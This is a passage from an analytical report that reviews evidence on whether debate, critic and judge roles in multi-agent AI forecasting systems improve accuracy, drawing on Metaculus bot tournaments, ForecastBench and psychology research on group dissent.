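For a similar reason, this method is of little use with assigned advocates. An advocate for No supports No on every question. If 60% of questions resolve No, it will be right 60% of the time however good its arguments are, and its weight will reflect only the base rate. A system could weight several judges or researchers by their records, but it would have to judge an advocate's case by its content.

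### Feedback on 44 meta-analyses

Judging by content is difficult to test because the people building these systems often use another model to decide which output is better. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) instead asked the people the output was for. They had built two multi-agent debate tools that comment on economics papers, and they expected both to beat a single pass by a leading model. They registered their plan in advance. For each of 44 meta-analyses, they asked the researchers who wrote it to rank three reports by how useful they were for improving the paper. The researchers didn't know which system had written which report, and all the reports had the same template and about the same length.

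In the authors' rankings of the reports from 1 to 3, the single pass came out ahead of one debate tool by 0.66 ranks (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and ahead of the other by 0.57 (0.16 to 0.95). The second tool used about thirty times as many tokens.

Feedback on a paper has no right answer, and the authors rated how useful a report seemed to them, not whether its criticisms were correct. Authors may also dislike a report that criticizes their work more harshly. So their ratings are only indirect evidence about whether debate finds more real problems.

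The finding about AI judges is more relevant to forecasting. Havranek and Irsova also had Gemini rank the reports, none of which a Gemini model had written, and it would have put the expensive debate tool first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while researchers who remembered the real report on their own paper usually ranked it first. If an AI judge of forecasts also favors the products of long debates, it will give them more weight than they deserve. This error would be harder to correct than in peer review, where researchers can assess the reports on their own papers, because nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known.

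## What forecasting tournaments show about role-split systems

Forecasting tournaments use questions that are still open when the AI systems answer, so the answers can't have leaked. Some entrants use critics, judges or opposing advocates, but because builders choose their own designs, it is hard to tell what any one part of a system contributed.

### Bots against professionals

FutureEval is Metaculus's series of live tournaments for forecasting bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions and had three days for each. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, but the professionals could read one another's forecasts and discuss them.

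Bots earn a peer score on each question, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered it:

peer score = 100 × ln(probability given to what happened / geometric mean of the others' probabilities for it)

A bot scores 15 on a question if it gave 70% to the outcome that occurred and the geometric mean of the other bots' forecasts for that outcome was 60%. The ten highest-ranked bots in spring had average scores between 13 and 19.

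To compare bots with professionals, Metaculus pools the ten best bots into a team, taking their median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It chooses the bots by their scores on questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions can't affect the choice. The head-to-head score works like a peer score between the two teams, and on yes-or-no questions it is 100 times the difference in their log loss.

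| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer result comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and we calculated its interval from the p-value of 0.935. A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means they gave about 1% less. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, and neither is the change between them.

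Individual bots trailed the professionals by more than the bot team did. On the shared questions in spring, the ten professionals had an average peer score of 22.6 and the ten highest-placed bots averaged 17.3, a gap of more than 5 points. The two teams were only 1.25 points apart, though the bot team used a slightly different set of bots. Pooling therefore seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals, who may have had less to gain from a median because they had already read one another's forecasts. By summer, according to Wilson, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

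ForecastBench, the benchmark used in several of the experiments described earlier, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). The institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected parity for November.

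The comparison is less direct than FutureEval's because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for differences in question difficulty. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, also objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. Dominus (2026) reports that of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 had done worse on market questions than the price they were shown, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore rank well on these questions by repeating the price, whatever its agents did.

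Cassi's system is role-split. It generates subquestions, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and sets the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's description doesn't mention opposing advocates or compare the final model with a plain average of the forecasts. In the *AIA Forecaster* system, a similar supervisor showed only a tiny improvement over a plain average.

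### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

Metaculus also varied the size of the bot team, adding bots in order of rank. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores worsened as the team grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 bots. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

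Weaker members can do this even if nobody's errors lean in the same direction. Suppose n forecasters have independent errors with variance v, so the variance of their average is v/n. Adding one forecaster whose errors have variance w makes the average worse if

(nv + w) / (n + 1)² > v / n, which simplifies to w > v × (2 + 1/n)

Adding a newcomer to ten forecasters does harm if its error variance is more than 2.1 times theirs, which means its typical error is about 1.45 times as large. A forecaster can exceed that threshold without being especially bad.

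But independent noise can't explain why accuracy never recovered in the largest teams, because with enough bots the errors would cancel out. If ten strong bots typically miss by 5 points and the rest by 15, the average of the best ten misses by 1.6 points, the average of 20 by 2.5, and the average of 274 by only 0.9.

Missing information fits the results better. Imagine that half of all events happen, and that only ten bots find an article that justifies a forecast of 90% or 10%. The rest find nothing and say 50%. Every bot is calibrated and none leans toward Yes or No, but the median gets steadily less informative:

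| Team | Median when the article points to Yes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The ten informed bots | 90% | 0.09 |
| Plus ten uninformed bots | 70% | 0.13 |
| Plus eleven or more uninformed bots | 50% | 0.25 |

Real bots differ by degrees, so the decline in a tournament is more gradual. A judge, unlike the median, might notice the article and side with the minority.

Designers of multi-agent systems have reason to avoid giving equal weight to agents that search worse or use a weaker model. The results don't show that ten is the right number. The highest spring score came from a team of four, and Metaculus found too much noise to prefer any size from one to ten.

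### Do bots with critics score higher?

After each tournament, Metaculus asks builders how their bots work. For spring 2026, it calculated how 33 features correlated with average peer score among 42 bots that had each answered at least 100 scored questions. These are the most relevant ones, with three of the strongest for comparison:

| Feature | Correlation with score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique or red-teaming | −0.07 | 0.675 |
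| More than one model in the ensemble | −0.10 | 0.535 |
| Scenario analysis | −0.10 | 0.518 |
| Combining several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.236 |
| Extremizing | −0.30 | 0.055 |
| Web scraping | +0.33 | 0.032 |
| Checking similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 as the final forecaster | +0.42 | 0.007 |

Red-teaming, which here means having a model attack the bot's own forecast, was unrelated to the score. This is weak evidence that it doesn't work, because with only 41 bots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.37 to 0.24. If half of the bots used a critic, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that they scored almost half a standard deviation higher than the others on average. The survey question also covers everything from a model rereading its own answer to a separate agent told to attack it, so it doesn't measure the effect of assigned advocates specifically.

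Mixing models had no benefit, which is more surprising because Schneider and Schramm found that groups of different models did better than groups of copies. The weaker-member effect may partly explain this. If GPT-5.4 was the best forecaster available, builders who combined it with other models may have lost some of its accuracy.

The lean against extremizing makes sense for agents that share most of their evidence. Several builders also complained about extremizing in their written answers, and one said that fixed adjustments in either direction "distorted the original prediction". The builders mostly chose the adjustment themselves, which is riskier than fitting one to past outcomes, as Platt scaling does.

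None of the 33 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. Four had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce. The strongest correlation, for GPT-5.4, had a corrected p-value of 0.238.

The previous survey is a good reason to take the correction seriously. In fall 2025, 39 builders responded, and Metaculus found that among prize winners, bots that kept their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum scored higher (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). So did bots that calculated base rates rigorously (r = 0.38). The analysis of the spring survey covered a different group of bots, but the same two features had almost no correlation with score (r = −0.03 and 0.02).

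A larger survey would reduce the noise but not the confounding. A builder whose bot keeps making bad forecasts may add a critic to fix them, which makes critics look harmful. Another with more time and money may add a critic along with better search and a stronger model, which makes critics look useful. Some builders changed models mid-season. Prize winners had to complete the survey, but it was optional for everyone else, so failed designs are probably underrepresented.

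Peer scores also combine calibration with resolution, and the survey analysis doesn't separate the two. A critic that made a bot more cautious but less able to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones could leave its score unchanged.

### Builders who tried opposing roles

The most relevant account in Metaculus's collection of advice comes from a builder who began with 13 roles, including a proponent, an opponent, domain analysts and synthesizers. The builder found that the roles "added cost and latency without proportional accuracy gains", replaced them with two models weighted 70% and 30%, and did better than in the fall tournament.

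The 13-role system roughly follows the bull-and-bear design, and its builder, who had a tournament score at stake, abandoned it. But the builder also stopped having a model summarize the research and switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and they say the model switch had a more measurable effect than any prompt change. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt that the 13 roles were worth using, but it doesn't show that they made the forecasts worse.

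Another builder wrote that "Debate is powerful" but gave no comparison. The same builder reported a disappointing season and blamed a switch to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. If the system still used debate after the switch, the debate apparently didn't correct the new model's overconfidence.

Other accounts are mostly about complexity in general. One builder finished 20th in the fall with three forecasting calls to two models, then added extremizing, blending with the crowd's forecast and several other features, and fell to about 63rd. Another builder added many new systems, assuming they couldn't hurt, and found that almost all were bad. That builder's forecasters were nearly independent, but they all made the same "very silly assumption" about how a question would resolve. None of them was assigned to challenge it. A critic might catch this sort of error if it didn't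 share the assumption.

Builders were more positive about giving agents separate jobs without setting them against each other. One cut costs and improved quality by using Opus for the forecast and lighter models for supporting tasks. Another moved away from a single agent because its reasoning became bloated and less coherent, but then found that the main agent could rely too much on its subagents' results. Two builders tried something like a judge. One used a stronger model to reconcile forecasts only when they disagreed sharply, but gave most of the credit to fixed base rates. The other had Claude Opus combine the forecasts, then went back to the median because the model wasn't reliably better.

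According to Metaculus, the winner of the Q2 2025 tournament, an open-source bot, wrote separate outside-view and inside-view forecasts. The outside view starts from how often similar events happen, and the inside view starts from the details of the case. Neither model call is told what to conclude, so the two forecasts can agree when the evidence warrants it, whereas an advocate for No must argue for No whatever the evidence. The win can't show how much the separation helped, though. In the same tournament, a Metaculus bot that used one standard prompt with OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96.

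### Personas that give the same number

Giving agents different personalities or specialities is a milder way to make them disagree. A prize winner in the fall 2025 tournament told Metaculus that using multiple personas had been a mistake, and that the model in the final stage was bad at being genuinely critical. Metaculus has also run two small tests, one with an informal bot in early 2025 and the other an unpublished experiment with a sample of 30. Both showed little or no improvement.

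An experiment outside the tournaments suggests why. In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, Jozefiak (2026) compared five copies of Claude Opus 5 given the same instructions with five given different ones. The second group included specialists in Hacker News, Reddit and X, a historian of trends, and an agent that could judge only the content in front of it. Each night, all ten agents forecast whether each of 30 new posts would reach a set level of popularity within 48 hours. Jozefiak fixed the scoring rule and the threshold for success in advance and gave both groups the same budget.

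On the first night, the five specialists explained their forecasts in very different terms, so their reasons alone would have looked like independent opinions, but they gave almost the same probabilities. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.909, compared with 0.959 among the clones. On 26 of the 30 posts, all five specialists were within 5 percentage points of one another.

The plan required the specialists to be less correlated than the clones, and Jozefiak concluded that diversity in the prompts was superficial unless a mechanism enforced it. Over the 14 nights, the specialists had the better pooled Brier score, 0.0225 against 0.0275, and won on nine nights. If the two groups were equally good, the specialists would still win at least nine nights about 21% of the time. A more serious problem is that Jozefiak had supplied a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15, and a constant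 forecast did as well as either group.

That makes the final scores nearly useless as a test of diversity. They are a good example of shared error, because ten agents with six different sets of instructions all received the same bad number. The agents also differed in the information they got, so even a clear win for the specialists wouldn't have shown that their roles were responsible.

### Nine months of model progress

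One tournament result appears to support more elaborate systems. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding, everything a builder adds around the model, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. In fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat Metaculus's own GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals 6 to 12 months of model progress.

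Alexander (2026) similarly estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

The Metaculus bots are a tougher comparison than a single model call because they generally search the news, run the same prompt five times and combine the answers. The best scaffolded bots therefore beat a small independent ensemble of the same model, so some of what builders add must be useful.

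But picking the five best bots after the tournament exaggerates the lead. In spring, the confidence intervals for the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide. With that much noise, the best five of 25 equally good bots would finish about 3 points above the group's average by luck.

The plain bots have dropped in the rankings over time, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Metaculus's best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus attributes the drop to models getting better at using the tools and procedures that builders give them.

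The estimate covers all of those tools and procedures together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of roles. In the fall survey, prize winners used an average of 1.75 research sources, compared with 1.00 for other builders, and made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7. Metaculus notes that builders usually divided these calls among research, forecasting, critique and combining the results. Many successful bots therefore included critics, but their success could also reflect the additional research and model calls.

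Extra computation can produce a gain of this size without any roles. In spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in all eight. In the pair that used GPT-5.1, the scores were 11.3 and 4.6, a difference of nearly 7 points. That is as large as many of the leads in the scaffolding estimate, but this pair includes the top-scoring Metaculus bot, so it probably overstates the typical gain from more reasoning.

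The published descriptions of two leading bots also don't mention an agent assigned to argue for Yes or No. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several research processes in parallel and combines multiple forecasts. The highest-placed open-source entry, nostreambot in 11th place, takes the median forecast of several leading models and includes xAI's Grok because its forecasts are less correlated with the others'. These are builders' summaries, and Metaculus warns against reading GreeneiBot2's as an explanation of its success. They are consistent with the survey's weak evidence that research matters more than extra reasoning steps. Bots whose builders had concentrated on reasoning tended to score slightly lower than those whose builders had concentrated on research (r = −0.26, p = 0.10).

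## What studies of human groups show about dissent and discussion

Psychologists were testing whether opposition improves human judgment decades before AI forecasters existed. Some of their experiments made comparisons that research on AI forecasts still lacks, such as one between sincere and assigned disagreement when both used the same arguments.

### Arguing with oneself

The closest human parallel to one model playing several roles is a person who argues against their own first answer. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that people judge evidence badly because they don't consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They tested this in two experiments with 150 participants, using evidence about social issues and impressions of personality. People were less inclined to dismiss evidence against their view when they imagined how they would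 have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. Telling people to be fair and unbiased helped less.

Those experiments measured bias, not the accuracy of estimates. Vul and Pashler measured accuracy in 2008 by asking people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either at once or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a plan they had registered in advance. The table gives mean squared errors, in squared percentage points:

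| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no delay | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, no delay | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The second guess was always worse than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. In the original experiment, averaging reduced the error of the first guess by 8% without a delay and by 18% with one. In the replication, the reductions were 8% and 10%. Steegen and colleagues describe the evidence that a delay helps as mixed.

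We can use these figures to estimate how much error a person's two guesses share. The squared error of the average of two guesses equals the sum of their squared errors and twice the product of their errors, all divided by four. Solving for the product gives an error correlation of about 0.80 for immediate guesses in the replication and 0.69 for guesses three weeks apart, if we count constant bias as shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors of two answers from the same model. The comparison is rough because they used different questions and a different scale, but people seem to repeat their own errors nearly as consistently as models do.

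### Does it help to look for reasons against the first guess?

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. They asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events. Half simply guessed again. The other half followed a procedure called dialectical bootstrapping, in which they assumed their first guess was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether it was too early or too late, and guessed again.

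Averaging the two guesses reduced error by 0.3% for students who just guessed again and by 4.1% for those who argued against their first guess. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced error by 7.1%. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a person's own opposing opinion is worth about half as much as someone else's.

But the advantage over guessing again is doubtful. White and Antonakis reanalyzed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that averaging reduced the typical error by 5.1 years in both groups, from 130.9 to 125.8 with the special instructions and from 130.5 to 125.4 without them.

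The two analyses disagree because they use medians differently. Herzog and Hertwig calculated each student's improvement on every question and took the median. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, which counts as zero improvement. A student who improves on 45% of questions, gets worse on 35% and repeats the guess on 20% has a median improvement of zero, however large the improvements are. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging.

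In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. They argued that people's reluctance to change their answers is a real psychological fact, so a measure of accuracy should reflect it. That is reasonable, but if the typical error falls by 5.1 years either way, these data give a forecaster little reason to add the instructions. (Herzog and Hertwig also reported gains when people forecast the 2007 Swiss election twice, once from their own perspective and once from that of someone unlike them.)

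The evidence for the advantage of another person's guess depends on the same disputed measure, and its advantage over a student's own opposing guess was not statistically clear. Still, the advantage is consistent with how often the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date, which was 7.9% of the time for repeated guesses, 13.6% for opposing guesses and 17.6% for guesses from two people.

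When the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, averaging them can help even if the second is less accurate than the first. If the first guess is too high by e and the second is too low by d, their average is off by half the difference between e and d, which is smaller than e as long as d is less than 3e. If both guesses are on the same side, averaging helps only if the second is more accurate than the first.

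In the growth example, where the first forecast was 45% and the ideal was 30%, averaging in any second forecast below 45%, even 0%, would bring the result closer to the ideal, and averaging in any forecast above 45% would move it further away. If the first forecast had been 25%, only a second forecast between 25% and 45% would help. Students using dialectical bootstrapping could choose which way to move, but an assigned advocate has to argue in one direction even if the first forecast was already too far in that direction.

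### Intelligence analysts and competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have adopted a more elaborate way for one person to consider alternatives. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst draws a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest points against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that this discards all supporting evidence, so a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1.

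Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British analysts, half of whom had just taken a half-day course in it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities.

| | Used the method | Did not |
|---|---|---|
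| Average error of each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |

The last two rows come from *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which examined the same analysts' written work. The method did not detectably improve accuracy. Its users did somewhat worse on the probabilities, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

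On this task, an analyst who neglected population shares could consider every alternative, weigh every characteristic correctly and still choose the least likely answer. When we repeated the calculation using only the characteristics, the Acanda tribe came out as the most likely, with a probability of 36%. But the Acanda make up only 5% of the population, and the correct probability is 8%, the lowest of the four.

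The method did help analysts recognize which characteristics were informative. Their ratings of usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But among analysts who used the method, those with better ratings did not give noticeably better probabilities. Advocates could similarly help a forecasting judge find the important evidence without helping it determine how much to change its probability.

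Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only negative evidence, so the experiment tested the method as analysts use it. The other group was also told to consider all four hypotheses and to explain why they rejected the losing ones. The experiment therefore shows that the elaborate procedure added little to a simple request to consider alternatives, but not that considering them is useless.

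Statistical corrections worked much better. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted probabilities across analysts then reduced the error to about 9 points, 61% below the original. Assigning 25% to every tribe would have given an error of 13 points, so the average analyst did worse than that even after the first correction.

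### Dissent that people mean

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and businesses later adopted the idea for group decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a devil's advocate is as useful as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments at Berkeley. In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The researchers had written all the messages each participant saw. In these messages, two members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. Depending on the condition, the third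 also agreed, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

When participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original position. The arguments were identical, so only the participants' beliefs about the dissenter could explain the difference.

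Part of that difference may be sensible, since a sincere dissenter's belief is itself evidence, while an advocate's assigned position is not.

But *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found a difference that this can't explain. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with scripted messages. In one condition, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the position the experimenter had assigned. Participants therefore had the same arguments and the same information about the dissenter's beliefs as with sincere dissent, but they produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissenter had not been asked to play a role. Spirituality & Health suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

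These findings don't contradict Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still be worse than a real dissenter. The two lines of research also measured different outcomes. Nemeth and colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, and neither experiment used a task with a correct answer, so we don't know whether sincere dissent would have produced more accurate forecasts.

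A third experiment measured how groups search for evidence, a task closer to forecasting. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups began with members who favored different options, and some used a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

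This is a reason for a forecasting system to look for disagreement among its runs before assigning a subagent to disagree. The nearest equivalent to a sincere dissenter is a run that reached a different forecast without being told to. A judge should give some weight to the disagreement itself, especially if that run used other evidence or a different model. Hiding an advocate's assignment might make the judge consider the advocate's arguments more carefully, but the judge would also mistake the assigned position for a sincere one.

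### Why discussion helps some crowds and not others

Research on discussion seems mixed. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Between rounds, some students saw the other students' estimates or the average. These students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the crowd did not become more accurate.

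Farrell replied in the same year that the individual students had become more accurate. Both findings can be true if the spread of the estimates shrinks by as much as their mean squared error. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50, learn the average of their estimates, and each move halfway toward it:

| | Estimates | Average | Mean squared error of individuals | Spread | Squared error of the average |
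|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 867 | 467 | 400 |
| After | 20, 25, 45 | 30 | 517 | 117 | 400 |

All three people are now closer to the truth, but their average hasn't moved. The first estimates ranged from 10 to 60, which included the true value and was a useful sign of uncertainty. The second range is narrower and excludes the true value. The exchange helps someone who takes advice from one member of the group, but someone who already had the average gains nothing and may become overconfident.

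Navajas and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about group discussion in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018). They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial estimates.

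Averaging the estimates of thousands of people leaves mostly the error they share, so discussion must have reduced some of that shared error, which is what supporters of adversarial forecasting hope to achieve.

The results probably differed mainly because of what people exchanged, since people in both experiments made their own estimates first. Lorenz's students saw only numbers, so they couldn't tell a well-informed estimate from a bad one. The groups in the audience could explain how they had worked out an answer, and a person who knew something useful could persuade the rest of the group. The groups also worked separately, so a mistake that one group adopted couldn't spread to the others.

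Discussion probably helps more with general-knowledge questions than with forecasting, since someone in the group may already know the answer. But in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), which used the same project as Baron and colleagues' study of extremizing, Mellers and colleagues found that teamwork also improved real forecasts. The teams had no assigned advocates, but members could share information and discuss their reasons. Teamwork improved both calibration and resolution, so it did more than make forecasts more cautious.

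Teams gain the most when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", in which nobody can find the best option from their own information alone. Suppose three interviewers all know the same three strengths of candidate B, and each also knows two strengths of candidate A that the others don't. Each interviewer counts three strengths for B and two for A, but together they know of six for A.

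In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile problem with four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed found the best candidate more often, even when none of them had preferred that candidate at first. A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong, because disagreement leads members to share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

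*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) sets out a procedure that keeps much of this benefit while limiting pressure to agree:

1. **Investigate:** each expert researches the question and privately makes an estimate.
2. **Discuss:** the experts see everyone's estimates without names, then discuss their reasons, their sources and what the question means.
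3. **Estimate:** each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate:** a facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula.

The first step records what each expert thought before hearing from the others, so a later change of mind is visible. The experts never have to agree, so one who remains unconvinced can still affect the result. Discussing what the question means could be especially useful for AI agents, which sometimes all misread a question's resolution rule in the same way.

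### From people to copies of a model

People in a group have read, learned and experienced different things, whereas copies of a model differ only in their prompts, their random word choices and the evidence they receive. If all the copies read the same summary, they have no private facts to reveal, so they can't get the main benefit that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in disagreement. Giving each agent different documents or its own search tool, as the InfoDelphi system does, makes the agents more like a human group.

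The success of separate discussion groups is also hard to reproduce with AI subagents. Twenty people in four groups have different histories, so what misleads one group may not mislead another. Four separate debates among copies of one model would all share that model's bias. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, much as another student's guess helped more than a student's own second guess.

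Unlike a person's second guess, an independent run of a model isn't influenced by the first answer. People remember their first guess, and Vul and Pashler tried to weaken its influence by waiting three weeks before asking for the second. An agent that revises its forecast within the same conversation is more like a person who guesses again at once. Even independent runs, though, share the knowledge and habits that produced the first answer.

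The lesson about exchanging reasons before numbers carries over to models more easily, because it concerns the information an agent receives. A person or model that sees only other agents' probabilities can copy them but can't check them. Deliberation among models has had mixed results even when they exchange reasons, so models may not benefit from the procedure as people do.

The social explanation for why devil's advocates fail may not apply to AI models. People may give up on persuading someone who is playing a role, or become defensive when that person attacks their view. A judge model that has not yet made a forecast has no position to defend. But if it makes a forecast before it sees the opposing case, it might defend that first answer, as Nemeth's participants did. A designer could test this by giving two judges the same opposing case, one before its first forecast and the other after.

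## What the evidence implies for high-stakes decisions

Suppose a water company can pay $1 million for backup pumps that would prevent $20 million of damage if a flood came this winter. If the probability of a flood is p, the expected damage is $20 million × p, so the pumps are worth buying when p is above 5%. A role-split system can put its forecast above 5% when the true probability is below it, or below 5% when the true probability is above it, leading the company to buy pumps that aren't worth the price or skip pumps that are.

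### How advocates move a small probability

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 2%, and the model gives that estimate under a neutral prompt. As in the earlier example of averaged advocates, the role prompts shift the estimate by 2 units of log-odds in each direction, so one advocate gives 13.1% and the other gives 0.3%. A judge that takes the midpoint of these probabilities gives 6.7%. Based on that estimate, the company spends $1 million to avoid $0.4 million of expected damage.

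For a rare event, this push always raises the forecast. With advocates this forceful, the company would buy the pumps whenever the model's neutral forecast was above about 1.5%, which would be the right threshold if a flood cost almost $70 million.

Now suppose the chance is really 10%, because a gate on an upstream dam is broken, but no subagent has discovered this. The neutral forecast is 1%, the advocates forecast 6.9% and 0.1%, and the judge forecasts 3.5%. The company keeps its $1 million and faces $2 million of expected damage.

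The false alarm costs $0.6 million and the missed warning costs $1 million. Advocates would therefore break even if they exposed three blind spots like the broken gate for every five false alarms they raised. None of the forecasting experiments measured how often advocates did either.

### Why average scores reveal little about rare events

The false alarm adds only 0.0022 to the expected Brier score for that question. If a test has 500 questions and 20 of them are like this one, the average score worsens by 0.00009. Liptay and colleagues' benchmark can detect only differences more than 40 times as large. Moving a forecast from 40% to 50% when 40% was right raises the expected Brier score by more than four times as much as the false alarm does, but it wouldn't change the company's decision.

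Testing only on rare events helps, but the test needs many of them. Suppose a system gives a 6.7% probability to each of 100 events whose true chance is 2%. About two-thirds of the time, two or fewer of them will happen. That result would be good evidence that the forecasts are too high, because it would occur only 3% of the time if 6.7% were right.

Blind spots are harder to detect because they affect only some questions. If one in ten of a system's 3% forecasts should have been 10% and the rest are right, 3.7% of the events will happen. Reliably distinguishing that rate from 3% would take about 5,000 resolved forecasts.

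A correction that improves average scores can also move the forecast for a rare event across the threshold for action. InfoDelphi's correction would turn a forecast of 2% into 7.6%. If the *AIA Forecaster* correction works by multiplying the log-odds, it would turn 10% into about 2%. Each correction suited the questions its designers used, but neither result shows how to adjust a small probability of a flood.

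Astral Codex Ten gives a real example of the difficulty. Two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty that would slow down AI and use cryptographic checks on data centers. The blog's author, who wants such a treaty, discounted both numbers because the question was so unlike those used to test forecasters. The author partly admits that this conclusion is convenient, but the objection is fair, because a good record on elections is weak evidence that a forecaster will be accurate about an unprecedented treaty.

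### When agreement isn't confirmation

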